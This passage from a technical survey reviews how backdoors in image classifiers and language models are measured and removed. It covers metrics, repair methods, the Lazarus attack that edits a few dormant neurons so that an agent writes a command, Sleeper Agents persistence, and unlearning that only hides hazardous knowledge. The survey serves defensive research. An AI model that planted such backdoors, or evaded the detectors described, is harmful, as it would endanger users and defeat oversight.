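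In each layer of $A$, the researcher picks the neurons with the largest trigger-activated change. She runs the same triggered images through all three networks and records the activations at those positions. She then compares the recordings using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a standard measure of similarity between networks. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are two such recordings, with one row per image and every column shifted to have a mean of zero. In its simplest form, CKA is

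$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 when both networks treat the same images as similar to each other, and close to 0 when their patterns are unrelated. If $S^{(l)}_{D,A}$ is the CKA between $D$ and $A$ in layer $l$, then over $N$ layers

$$\rho_{\mathrm{BEC}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}$$

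The term $S^{(l)}_{C,A}$ measures how similar even a clean network is to the backdoored one, and $S^{(l)}_{A,A}$ is always 1. The backdoored network therefore has a BEC of 1 and the clean network has a BEC of 0. If the repaired network's CKA is 0.8 in some layer and the clean network's is 0.5, that layer contributes $(0.8-0.5)/(1-0.5)=0.6$.

Zhu, Liang and Wu report their values only in a plot. FST had a notably high BEC, while FT-SAM, I-BAU and Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU) had relatively low values. FST's high value makes sense because BEC compares feature maps, which FST's new classifier layer doesn't change directly.

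They also showed that attackers could reactivate many of the leftover backdoors, and that for most attacks, reactivation worked better on networks with a higher BEC. However, each correlation covers only six repair methods. One of them, Neural Cleanse, didn't change the ASR of four of the seven backdoored networks, so it probably left those networks unmodified. An unrepaired network has a BEC of 1 and a working backdoor, and one such point among six can account for much of a correlation.

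In the BI-BAU paper, Zhu and colleagues, a different group, give numerical values for seven attacks on ResNet-18. They used only the last ten convolutional layers and rescaled the BEC to lie between 0 and 1, because some values were negative. On their scale a clean network scores about 0.12 and a backdoored one about 0.88. The next table converts their values back to the original scale and sets them beside the same paper's retuning results for the same seven attacks:

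| Repair | Average BEC | Lowest and highest BEC | Average ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 0.48 | 0.29, 0.69 | 44.1% |
| I-BAU | 0.46 | 0.06, 0.69 | – |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.43 | 0.14, 0.67 | – |
| BTI-DBF | −0.01 | −0.46, 0.18 | 71.2% |
| SAU | −0.03 | −0.32, 0.11 | 80.4% |
| BI-BAU | −0.10 | −0.56, 0.13 | 9.6% |

SAU removes the backdoor about as well as BI-BAU does, as measured by BEC. But after retuning, SAU's networks have an ASR of 80.4%, well above that of ANP's networks, even though ANP's BEC is much higher. The paper's accuracy figures suggest that some repairs were run separately for the two experiments, but this is unlikely to explain so large a gap. A low BEC therefore doesn't show that a network will resist relearning the backdoor.

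The negative values suggest why. A network can't contain less of a backdoor than one that never had it, so a BEC of −0.56 must reflect some other change. SAU and BI-BAU both train on altered images, which probably also changes activations unrelated to the trigger. The trigger may also still produce a clear signal in neurons that BEC doesn't examine.

BEC can also be too high. The repaired network inherits its neuron positions from the backdoored one, while a neuron in the same position in a separately trained clean network may do something entirely different. The repaired network can therefore resemble the backdoored one more closely than the clean network does, simply because both have the same ordinary features in the same positions. A network repaired with the true trigger would be a useful control, but Zhu and colleagues don't report its BEC.

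### Comparing the trigger's effect before and after repair

Researchers can also measure the trigger's remaining effect more directly by computing each neuron's trigger-activated change before and after the repair and comparing the values.

This measurement is most informative in the last layer of features, because the classifier layer is linear. If $\Delta$ is the change that the trigger makes to an image's features, it changes the score of class $j$ by exactly $w_j\cdot\Delta$. Suppose one feature rises by 3 when the trigger is present, and its weight is 2 for "airplane" and −1 for "truck". The trigger then raises the airplane score relative to the truck score by $3\times(2+1)=9$. A repair that sets both weights to zero removes this effect, but the feature still rises by 3, so restoring the weights restores the backdoor. If the repair instead removes the trigger detector, the feature no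 longer rises, and restoring the weights does not bring the backdoor back.

Zhu, Liang and Wu make this comparison visually, showing activations in the last four convolutional layers with the neurons ordered by trigger-activated change in the backdoored network. The neurons that responded most strongly to the trigger before the repair still stood out afterwards.

A trigger such as the faint cartoon changes activations even in a clean network, so the measure needs a clean network as its baseline. A repair could also shrink the measured change without affecting any prediction, for example by dividing a layer's outputs by ten while the next layer multiplies them by ten. Researchers should therefore compare the trigger's effect on activations with the ordinary variation between images. They should also include all neurons, in case the response has moved to different ones.

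### Estimating the effect without the trigger

A defender can't calculate $\Delta$, but *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* estimates it from clean images. For each class $k$, the method finds the smallest shift $s_k$ that would move every clean image into that class:

$$\min_{s_k}\;\tfrac12\|s_k\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)\cdot\big(\phi(\theta;x_i)+s_k\big)\ge 0\;\text{ for every image } i \text{ and class } j\ne k$$

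The defender needs to keep only the hardest image for each competing class. With 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, this reduces 22,500 constraints to nine, and a standard solver can find a solution. A solution always exists if the differences $w_k-w_j$ are linearly independent.

The reasoning is that poisoning moves the target class's boundary closer to ordinary images, so its shift should be unusually short. The method measures how many standard deviations each shift's length lies from the average over all classes. Across six attacks on each of three datasets, the target class always had the shortest shift:

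| Dataset | Target class in backdoored networks | Lowest class in a clean network | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −2.92 to −2.35 | −1.48 | −2.0 |
| GTSRB | −4.65 to −2.66 | −1.52 | −2.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | −6.85 to −4.18 | −2.45 | −3.5 |

The separation is good, but the table has only one clean network per dataset, which is too few to estimate the false alarm rate reliably. The threshold also differs between datasets. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports a strong correlation between the estimated shift and the real trigger-activated change.

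For the repair, the defender trains the network to give shifted images their correct labels. The following averages cover six attacks on ResNet-18, with 5% clean data. Each cell gives clean accuracy, followed by the ASR:

| Repair | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.73% / 99.71% | 94.23% / 98.95% |
| TSBD | 79.76% / 47.38% | 93.18% / 74.99% |
| FST | 93.44% / 39.93% | 89.68% / 35.53% |
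| FT-SAM | 92.86% / 2.02% | 94.57% / 34.09% |
| SAU | 89.96% / 1.14% | 92.85% / 0.09% |
| Reconstructed shift | 92.24% / 2.43% | 93.94% / 2.39% |

Only the new method combines a low ASR with little loss of accuracy on both datasets. Its weakest CIFAR-10 result was an ASR of 10.88% on BadNets.

TSBD does far worse here than in Lin and colleagues' experiments, where its ASR on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.18%. Against BadNets, it left an ASR of 91.38% and a clean accuracy of 29.22%, which looks more like a failed training run than a backdoor that is hard to remove. Against Blended, it left an ASR of 3.66%, close to the original result. The attacks and networks differ somewhat, but this independent test suggests that TSBD's default settings are less reliable than the original results imply.

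A defender could recalculate the shifts after a repair and check whether the target class still stands out. This would be one of the few ways to measure what remains of the backdoor without having the trigger. It would be weak evidence after this repair, though, because the repair trains the network to resist the same shift that the defender would be measuring.

### A definition of complete unlearning

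Zhu and colleagues, the BI-BAU group, define success by comparison with a clean network. They treat the clean task, the backdoor and its removal as three tasks that a network learns one after another, ending with weights $\theta_c$, $\theta_b$ and $\theta_u$. Unlearning is complete if the final network $f_u$ gives the same outputs as the clean network $f_c$ on both clean and triggered inputs:

$$f_u(x)=f_c(x)\quad\text{for all } x\in X_{\text{clean}}\cup X_{\text{triggered}}$$

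This definition is stricter than a low ASR, because a triggered truck must get whatever label a clean network would give it. But it covers only outputs, so a network that still detects the trigger can satisfy it perfectly as long as the trigger doesn't change the output. "Complete" unlearning therefore doesn't mean that the mechanism is gone.

The order of the tasks is an assumption, since ordinary poisoned training teaches the clean task and the backdoor together. To test it, Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on BadNets data in three ways: both tasks together, mostly the backdoor first, and mostly the clean task first. All three networks ended with similar clean accuracy and ASR. But BadNets is an easy case because its trigger has little in common with ordinary image features.

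To derive conditions for complete unlearning, they approximate the network as linear in its weights, with a fixed gradient $\nabla f_0(x)$ for each input. The difference between the repaired and clean networks is then

$$f_u(x)-f_c(x)=\nabla f_0(x)\cdot\big[(\theta_u-\theta_b)+(\theta_b-\theta_c)\big]$$

For clean inputs, they assume that learning the backdoor changed nothing, so $\nabla f_0(x)\cdot(\theta_b-\theta_c)=0$. The repair must then also move the weights at right angles to the gradients of clean inputs. For triggered inputs, they conclude that the repair must reverse the weight change that introduced the backdoor, so $\theta_u-\theta_b=-(\theta_b-\theta_c)$.

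Reversing the backdoor's movement of the weights satisfies the equation, but it isn't the only repair that does. Suppose a triggered input has the gradient $(1,0)$ and the backdoor moved two weights by $(2,5)$. A repair of $(-2,-5)$ restores the clean output, but so does $(-2,7)$ or any other movement whose first component is −2. Many different sets of weights therefore meet the definition, even in this simplified model.

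BI-BAU tries to alter images so that the backdoored network gives each one the target label but a clean network would give it the true label. The defender has no clean network, so the method uses the partly repaired network in its place and alternates between making the images and training on them. Some extra terms push the images and weights along the estimated backdoor direction, and others protect performance on the clean task.

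An ablation on four attacks supports the first group of terms. Training on altered images without extra terms left an ASR of 5.32%, which rose to 65.67% after retuning. With the backdoor-direction terms, the ASR after retuning was 6.82%, but clean accuracy fell from 85.12% to 80.82%. Adding the terms that protect the clean task raised clean accuracy to 84.16%, with an ASR of 5.50% after retuning.

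BI-BAU removed backdoors less thoroughly in other tests. On Tiny-ImageNet, the version that doesn't require the target class had an average ASR of 31.91% after retuning, with SIG at 96.72%. The version that is given the target class averaged 13.53%, and repair with the true trigger averaged 4.24%. On a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, both versions averaged 18% to 19%.

The networks also fall short of the definition on clean images, because BI-BAU lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by six points. Zhu and colleagues chose different settings for attacks whose features overlap with the clean task, which a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't do.

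### Masks that keep the backdoor

Most pruning methods check whether removing certain neurons stops the backdoor. In *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) also check whether the backdoor still works when they keep those neurons and remove the ones most important for the clean task.

Their method gives each channel a mask value $a$ and a sharing value $s$, both between 0 and 1. With $\sigma$ for an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, the mask and its inverse are

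$$a'=\sigma\big(k(a-0.5)\big)+s\,\sigma\big(k(0.5-a)\big),\qquad \bar a'=\sigma\big(k(0.5-a)\big)+s\,\sigma\big(k(a-0.5)\big)$$

The constant $k=20$ makes the switch sharp. If $a=0.9$ and $s=0$, the mask keeps the channel and the inverse removes it. If $s=1$, both keep the channel, so channels that serve both tasks can stay in both versions of the network.

The defender does not have the trigger, so they use the inverse-masked network to create altered images that are likely to exploit the backdoor, then adjust the mask until the pruned network labels those images correctly. The altered images usually fell into the target class more often than chance would predict, and the more often they did, the lower the attack success rate tended to be after repair. This is reasonable evidence that the inverse mask retains part of the backdoor.

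With 100 clean images per class, the method's median ASR was 4.2%, compared with 3.3% for FT-SAM and 2.3% for SAU. Dunnett and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could reactivate the backdoors in ten repaired GTSRB networks, covering five attacks and two architectures. After reactivation, the ASR averaged 60.4% for their method, 61.1% for FT-SAM and 40.3% for SAU. They write that their method stayed below 50% in half the cases, but their table shows that it did so in only four of the ten.

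SAU's advantage is smaller than these averages suggest. Its networks correctly labelled only about a third as many reactivated images as clean images, roughly the same as with the other two methods. Many of the images that were not assigned to the target class got another wrong label. Dunnett and colleagues report no results for clean networks. Zhu, Liang and Wu found that clean networks are also vulnerable to such attacks, though to a lesser degree, so some of the 40% to 60% may be unrelated to the original backdoor.

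### Why distance from the old weights proves little

How far a repair moves the weights is an unreliable measure of its success, because networks with very different weights can compute exactly the same function. The measure's advantage is that it requires neither the trigger nor a clean network.

For example, suppose a network has two features, and the trigger changes them by $(1,0)$. If the airplane neuron's weights are $(3,0)$, the trigger raises the airplane score by 3. If we swap the two features, along with every weight that leads into or out of them, the trigger changes the features by $(0,1)$ and the airplane weights become $(0,3)$, so the score still rises by 3. The cosine similarity between the old and new airplane weights is zero, but every prediction is the same.

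Even a cosine of −1 between the old and new airplane weights does not guarantee that the backdoor is gone. Subtracting twice the old airplane weights from all ten output neurons gives that cosine without changing any prediction.

Conversely, a small change can be enough to stop a backdoor. If the trigger acts through a single strong connection, setting that weight to zero disables the backdoor and leaves every other weight unchanged.

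ULRL's penalty applies only to the reset output neurons, so its gradient with respect to the feature extractor's weights $\theta$ is zero. The loss on clean images also does little to stop the feature extractor from detecting the trigger. A low cosine at the end of training therefore shows that the output weights changed, but it provides no evidence about trigger features in earlier layers.

Distance can sometimes be useful, since Min and colleagues found that backdoors returned less easily when their repair moved the weights further from their backdoored values. But they varied only one setting of one method, and the same distance could mean something different after another repair. A better measure would give more importance to weight changes that affect the outputs. BI-BAU does this during training with the Fisher information, which estimates how sensitive the network's predictions are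 to weight changes in each direction.

### Probes and activation patching

A linear probe could test whether the repaired network's features still contain information about the trigger. The researcher trains a linear classifier to distinguish triggered from clean images using only those features. She does the same with a network that never had a backdoor, because any network's features may respond to a checkerboard in the corner. If the probe does clearly better on the repaired network, some trigger detection has probably survived. A probe can't show whether the network uses this information, though.

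Activation patching tests whether a network uses a component by copying that component's activations from one run into another. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a LessWrong post, applies this method to a backdoored language model. It runs the model on a clean input and replaces the activation of one attention head, a component that moves information between words, with that head's average over triggered inputs. The resulting increase in the probability of the backdoored output is the head's causal indirect effect. The post then switches off the heads with the largest effects and measures the ASR again. This locates parts of the backdoor to repair, and a similar experiment on the repaired model could show whether other heads still carry it.

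There seem to be no published probe or patching studies of networks repaired with ULRL, TSBD or FST. The closest equivalent is the watermark experiment in which Adi and colleagues restored the original output layer and most of the secret labels returned. A researcher could easily run the same test on ULRL by restoring the old weights of the one or two reset neurons, keeping the retrained feature extractor, and measuring the ASR on triggered images. A high ASR would show that the trigger features had survived in a form the old weights could still use. A low ASR would be harder to interpret, because the features might have changed just enough to stop matching the old weights.

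| Measure | True trigger | Clean model | Original weights | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor existence coefficient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Whether suspicious neurons still respond as they did before repair | General changes from training lower it; shared ordinary features raise it |
| Trigger-activated change before and after repair | Yes | Yes, as a baseline | Yes | How much the trigger still changes each neuron | Rescaled activations; responses that the network ignores |
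| Reconstructed shift | No | Helpful for setting the threshold | No | Whether one class is unusually easy to reach | Training against the same shift; classes that are naturally close |
| Agreement with a clean model | Yes | Yes | No | Whether the backdoor affects outputs | A detector that remains but is disconnected |
| ASR after reactivation | Yes | Yes, as a control | No | Whether altered triggers still work | Ordinary weaknesses that clean networks also have |
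| Distance from the old weights | No | No | Yes | How far the repair moved the weights | Different weights that compute the same function |
| Linear probe | Yes | Yes, as a control | No | Whether the features still reveal the trigger | Visible triggers that any network detects |
| Restoring the old output weights | Yes | Helpful as a control | Yes | Whether surviving features can still drive the backdoor | Features that survive but no longer match the old weights |

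## Selective resets in language models

Researchers have tested most of these repairs only on image classifiers. ULRL also works on a vision transformer, but that network has ten output neurons, one per class. A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it has no equivalent of the "airplane" neuron.

A language model's last layer has an output neuron for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000, and the planted behaviour may involve any of these tokens. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied several backdoors, including one that makes the model continue an English text in French. No single token stands for "French". If the planted behaviour is a command for the computer to run, its tokens are ones the model needs for ordinary programming, so resetting their output neurons would also damage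 the model's ability to program.

The attack success rate (ASR) also needs a new definition for language models, because there is no target class. It is the share of triggered prompts after which the model shows the planted behaviour. To measure it for the French backdoor, Bouger and colleagues had the model generate 25 tokens after the trigger and used a program to identify the language of the output.

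Choosing clean data for retraining is harder for language models than for image classifiers. A few hundred images can represent ten classes, but no collection of text covers everything a language model can do, and retraining can damage whatever the collection leaves out. When Bouger and colleagues planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B by training it on educational web pages, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 74.7 to 70.0. They attribute the loss to the extra training, not to the backdoors.

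### A neuron with a fixed output

The neurons of a language model are mostly in its feed-forward layers, which alternate with attention layers that move information between tokens. For each token the model carries a long vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. If $h$ is the normalised stream entering a feed-forward layer with $N$ neurons, a common design adds

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}a_n(h)\,w_n^{\text{out}},\qquad a_n(h)=\mathrm{silu}\big(w_n^{\text{gate}}\!\cdot h\big)\,\big(w_n^{\text{in}}\!\cdot h\big)$$

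The function $\mathrm{silu}(z)=z/(1+e^{-z})$ is close to zero when $z$ is strongly negative and close to $z$ when $z$ is large. The gate and input weights therefore determine when the neuron is active and how strongly. The output vector $w_n^{\text{out}}$ is the same for every input, so the neuron can only add or subtract different amounts of it.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is easy to interpret by its output, but a defender who reset it to remove the association with the password cracker would probably also weaken the one with the Gospel.

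In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, which should make suspicious neurons easier to identify. However, the researchers usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, so resetting one or two would rarely remove something the model had learned through ordinary training.

### A backdoor in seven neurons

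An attacker can still deliberately fit a backdoor into a handful of neurons. *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft study by Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), showed that fewer than ten neurons in the final feed-forward layer are enough if the attacker can edit the model's weights. The attack, called Lazarus, takes over dormant neurons, which hardly affect the model's predictions on ordinary text. When the trigger appears, these neurons make the model write a short command, which an AI agent with access to a user's computer might then run.

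In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for command-line work, seven of the layer's more than 12,000 neurons produced the command in at least 98.8% of triggered test contexts and in none of the untriggered ones. The attack was less reliable on the larger Qwen3.6-27B, where two versions with six edited neurons had attack success rates of 51.0% and 83.7%. Zeng and colleagues measured what the models would write next in recorded sessions and did not let the triggered agents act freely. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

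Editing a model's weights can insert the compact kind of backdoor that selective resets assume, and the edit leaves marks in the weights. Zeng and colleagues built a detector that checks the final feed-forward layer for neurons with unusually large or small weights, or with output vectors that align unusually closely with one token. It doesn't need a clean copy of the model for comparison. In tests, it flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%).

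All the edited models were variants of three base models and were made with the same family of edits, so the detector might do worse against an attacker who makes a different kind of edit. On a public model hub where one model in 1,000 contained such a backdoor, scanning 1,000 models would wrongly flag about 97 clean ones and probably catch the bad one.

Zeng and colleagues also asked two AI models to inspect the weights of 114 edited and 103 clean models, one at a time. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited models and wrongly flagged only one of the clean models, but gave no verdict on the other 102. Claude Opus 5.5 classified 96 of the clean models as clean, but also 47 of the edited ones.

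A defender with a trusted copy of the base model should find the altered neurons more easily, because Lazarus changes a few weight vectors by a lot, while ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights. The defender could then copy the original weights back into those neurons, which would be a better reset than random values or zeros. Zeng and colleagues call fine-pruning the closest existing defence, but they leave open whether any particular pruning rule would remove the planted command.

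### Why clean training barely changes silent neurons

As in an image classifier, a neuron that is silent on clean data receives almost no gradient from it, so fine-tuning on clean text is unlikely to remove a backdoor like this. Let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For one neuron and one token, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{w^{\text{out}}}\mathcal{L}=a(h)\,\delta,\qquad \nabla_{w^{\text{gate}}}\mathcal{L}=\big(\delta\cdot w^{\text{out}}\big)\,\mathrm{silu}'\big(w^{\text{gate}}\!\cdot h\big)\,\big(w^{\text{in}}\!\cdot h\big)\,h$$

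Suppose $w^{\text{gate}}\cdot h$ is 2 for an active neuron and −10 for a silent one. Then silu is 1.76 for the active neuron and −0.00045 for the silent one, and its slopes are 1.09 and −0.00041, respectively. If everything else is equal, the gradient for the silent neuron's output vector is about 3,900 times smaller than the active neuron's, and the gradient for its gate weights is about 2,700 times smaller.

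Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so a small gradient can still produce a noticeable step. But the gradients from clean text don't steer those steps towards removing the backdoor.

A reset doesn't depend on the gradient, but the outcome depends on which of the neuron's weights the defender overwrites. If she zeroes only the output vector, the neuron has no effect for now but still detects the trigger. Training on a few triggered examples would then give the output vector a large gradient and could quickly restore the backdoor. If she zeroes all three weight vectors, every gradient for the neuron is also zero, so it stays off permanently, as after pruning. Setting all three to random values would erase the detector and let the neuron learn something new.

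She would also need a different way to find the neurons. ULRL and TSBD select the weights that change most during clean unlearning. Silent neurons also receive very little gradient during unlearning, so the seven Lazarus neurons would probably rank near the bottom. Fine-pruning instead removes the neurons that are least active on clean data. That should remove the seven, but it would also remove any neurons for languages or subjects missing from the clean text.

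### Backdoors learned in training

A backdoor that a model learns from poisoned text may be much less compact. Bouger and colleagues review several attempts to locate such backdoors, which were often traced to attention heads. In one 2025 study they review, Yu and colleagues suppressed the planted behaviour by switching off about 3% of the heads. A repair that reset only feed-forward neurons would leave those heads unchanged.

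Resetting the heads could also impair the model's normal abilities. Lasnier and colleagues found in 2026 that, in models with language-switching backdoors, the heads that respond to the trigger largely overlap with the heads that normally encode the output language. The model needs these shared heads when a user asks it to respond in French, for example.

Feed-forward neurons seem to follow the same pattern. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. The fine-tuned models included some with planted backdoors and some that had picked up broader bad behaviour from narrow training. Fine-tuning mostly reused functions the neurons had acquired in pretraining, and examining the changed neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

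A defender can use the base model to help find suspicious neurons, but those neurons probably also serve ordinary functions, which resetting them to random values would destroy. Restoring their base weights would preserve those functions and remove only what fine-tuning added, including anything useful. This would not help if the base model itself were poisoned.

Backdoors that researchers plant for experiments may also be easier to find than real ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that training a model on a narrow subject shifts its activations enough to reveal that subject, even on random text. The shift mostly disappears when the training data also includes ordinary pretraining text, which an attacker could easily add.

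### Safety training and its alternatives

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that training can leave a backdoor in place. They planted backdoors in language models by fine-tuning, and the backdoors survived later safety training. Zeng and colleagues note that Hu and colleagues reported the same persistence in 2026 for backdoors that enter through poisoned pretraining data and make agents run commands.

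Bouger and colleagues have since shown that training aimed at one backdoor can weaken others that the defender doesn't know about. They used six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with one to eight billion parameters. Each model had up to eight backdoors, each with its own trigger of three rare words. Some of the backdoors switched the language to French or German, some changed the sentiment, some put the text in capitals or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB".

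To remove one backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text. In 1% of the examples, they inserted that backdoor's trigger but kept the original continuation, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers left all the backdoors working, so the removals weren't just forgetting caused by further training.

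One suggested defense is to plant new backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of removing an attacker's as well. The Gaperon models provide the closest thing to a test, because they acquired their language backdoors during pretraining. Bouger and colleagues later added a lower-case backdoor, and removing it also reduced the attack success rate of the older language backdoors.

The exception is fixed sentences, whose attack success rate stayed close to 100% even after other kinds of backdoor were removed. This is a serious limitation, because a command like the one in Lazarus is also a fixed string.

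All the main experiments used triggers of the same form, so the models may have learned to ignore any group of three rare words. When Bouger and colleagues replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor did weaken the French one.

They explain the transfer by similar changes inside the model. For each removal, they measured how much the activations in every attention head and feed-forward layer shifted on triggered text. The more closely these shifts matched those from removing the French backdoor directly, the lower the French ASR was, with a rank correlation of 0.91 on Llama-3.1-8B. Some of this correlation is almost inevitable, because any training that stops the model from switching to French must change what happens after the French trigger, and those changes are likely to resemble the ones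 from a direct removal.

### Subtracting the backdoor from the weights

If the defender knows the trigger, she can try to subtract the backdoor from the whole model at once. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, tested this on CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions. They start from the backdoored weights $\theta_b$ and train the model further on triggered examples with the attacker's label, which gives the weights $\theta_{b+t}$. The difference shows in which direction the backdoor gets stronger, and they move the original weights the other way:

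$$\hat\tau=\theta_{b+t}-\theta_b,\qquad \hat\theta=\theta_b-\alpha\,\hat\tau$$

If two weights are $(1.0,\,0.4)$ before the extra training and $(1.2,\,0.4)$ after it, the difference is $(0.2,\,0)$. With $\alpha=3$ the repaired weights are $(0.4,\,0.4)$.

The next table shows results for CLIP as an image classifier, using 2,000 triggered examples. Each cell gives clean accuracy, followed by the ASR:

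| Dataset | Attack | Before repair | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | BadNets | 74.43% / 91.40% | 70.68% / 1.25% |
| SUN397 | Blended | 74.72% / 99.92% | 73.36% / 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | BadNets | 88.77% / 99.96% | 85.61% / 0.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | Blended | 88.71% / 99.98% | 85.17% / 0.18% |
| ImageNet-1K | BadNets | 67.23% / 93.56% | 63.85% / 1.96% |
| ImageNet-1K | Blended | 67.50% / 99.91% | 66.06% / 0.00% |

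The results are good even on a dataset as large as ImageNet-1K. Abdelraheem and colleagues interpret them as evidence that the backdoor and the clean task occupy separate directions in the weights. The backdoor could still be spread over many neurons, since one direction can involve every weight in the network. A defender who doesn't know the trigger estimates it first, and Abdelraheem and colleagues report that the repaired model then keeps more than 90% of its clean accuracy.

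### Training for consistency

Defenders who know the trigger sometimes use a simpler form of unlearning, raising the loss on triggered examples that carry the attacker's label. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) explains why this can leave the trigger active. Each step lowers the score of the attacker's label and raises the scores of all the others. In a film review classifier with only two labels, a trigger that forced "positive" may instead force "negative". The trigger would still control the answer, even though the attack success rate for the original label would be zero.

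Their method, TICU, instead trains the model to respond to a text $x$ in the same way with and without the trigger. If $p$ and $q$ are the predicted probabilities for the clean and triggered versions, and $r$ and $r'$ are the model's internal representations of them, the loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L}(p,y)+\lambda_1\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big]+\lambda_2\big[1-\cos(r,r')\big]+\lambda_3\,\|\theta-\theta_b\|_2^2$$

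KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal. The representation term should weaken both the trigger detector and its effect on the label. But the last term keeps the weights close to the backdoored ones, while ULRL, FST and PAM all push them away. Min, Qin and colleagues found that backdoors returned more easily when the repaired weights stayed close to the backdoored ones, so TICU would be a good candidate for the retuning test.

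Chapagain and colleagues report that TICU reduces the trigger's effect on predictions in models ranging from BERT, with 110 million parameters, to Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2, with about seven billion each. All the models classified text using two or four labels, so the experiments don't cover backdoors that produce outputs of many tokens. To use TICU, the defender also needs the trigger or a reconstruction of it.

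CROW, which the ULRL team developed with Yige Li for models that write text, doesn't require the trigger. They observed that a trigger makes a backdoored model's internal state change abruptly from one layer to the next, while in a clean model it changes smoothly. CROW fine-tunes the model on a small set of clean prompts, slightly perturbs the prompts' internal representations to imitate a trigger, and penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring layers. They report large reductions in ASR on Llama 2, CodeLlama and Mistral models. CROW doesn't reset any neurons, and its penalty applies to activations instead of weights.

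An earlier method for BERT comes closer to the penalties in ULRL and FST. In *Removing Backdoors in Pre-trained Models by Regularized Continual Pre-training* (2023), Zhu, Cui and colleagues continued BERT's original training on plain text while penalising the size of the weights in chosen layers. Training on plain text preserves the weights used for ordinary language, and the penalty shrinks the rest. The average ASR over three tasks fell from 99.88% to 8.10%. They decided against selecting neurons because those least active on clean text may not be the ones that carry the backdoor.

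Correcting a model's activations as it runs, without changing its weights, has worked less well. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to disable the backdoors in 16 models by adding a fixed vector to their activations. A general-purpose vector, made without the trigger, did no better than random ones. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's written answers, which matters for any repair evaluated only with such tests.

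### Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

These studies mostly judge success by the model's behavior, but work on a related problem, unlearning, shows that this can be misleading. Developers use unlearning to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models trained this way and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge without removing it.

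According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), some of the 23 models scored close to 25% on a four-option cybersecurity test, no better than guessing. But when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before.

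In several models with about 460,000 neurons, resetting a few dozen neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. The result resembles that of Adi and colleagues' experiment, which restored a watermarked network's old output layer. It also shows that training can concentrate the suppression of a behaviour in very few neurons, even when the knowledge behind that behaviour is spread over many.

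Some of the unlearning methods had in effect planted a backdoor of their own, which disrupted the model's computation when the text was about cybersecurity. For two methods, removing a single direction from the activations raised how often the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

Retraining has also exposed hidden knowledge. According to the same news report, Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts, then asked about others that the models couldn't infer from them. Accuracy on those other facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. This experiment resembles the retuning test, with facts in place of triggers. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* that a model can pass standard tests of forgetting and still reveal the information when the questions and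 prompts change.

### Whether anyone has tried the full repair

Finding, resetting and retraining has a precedent in smaller language models. Chapagain and colleagues list fine-purifying, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023, among earlier defences. The method looks for weights that changed abnormally during fine-tuning, resets them to their values in a clean pretrained model, and then trains on a small clean dataset. The defender must have that clean pretrained model.

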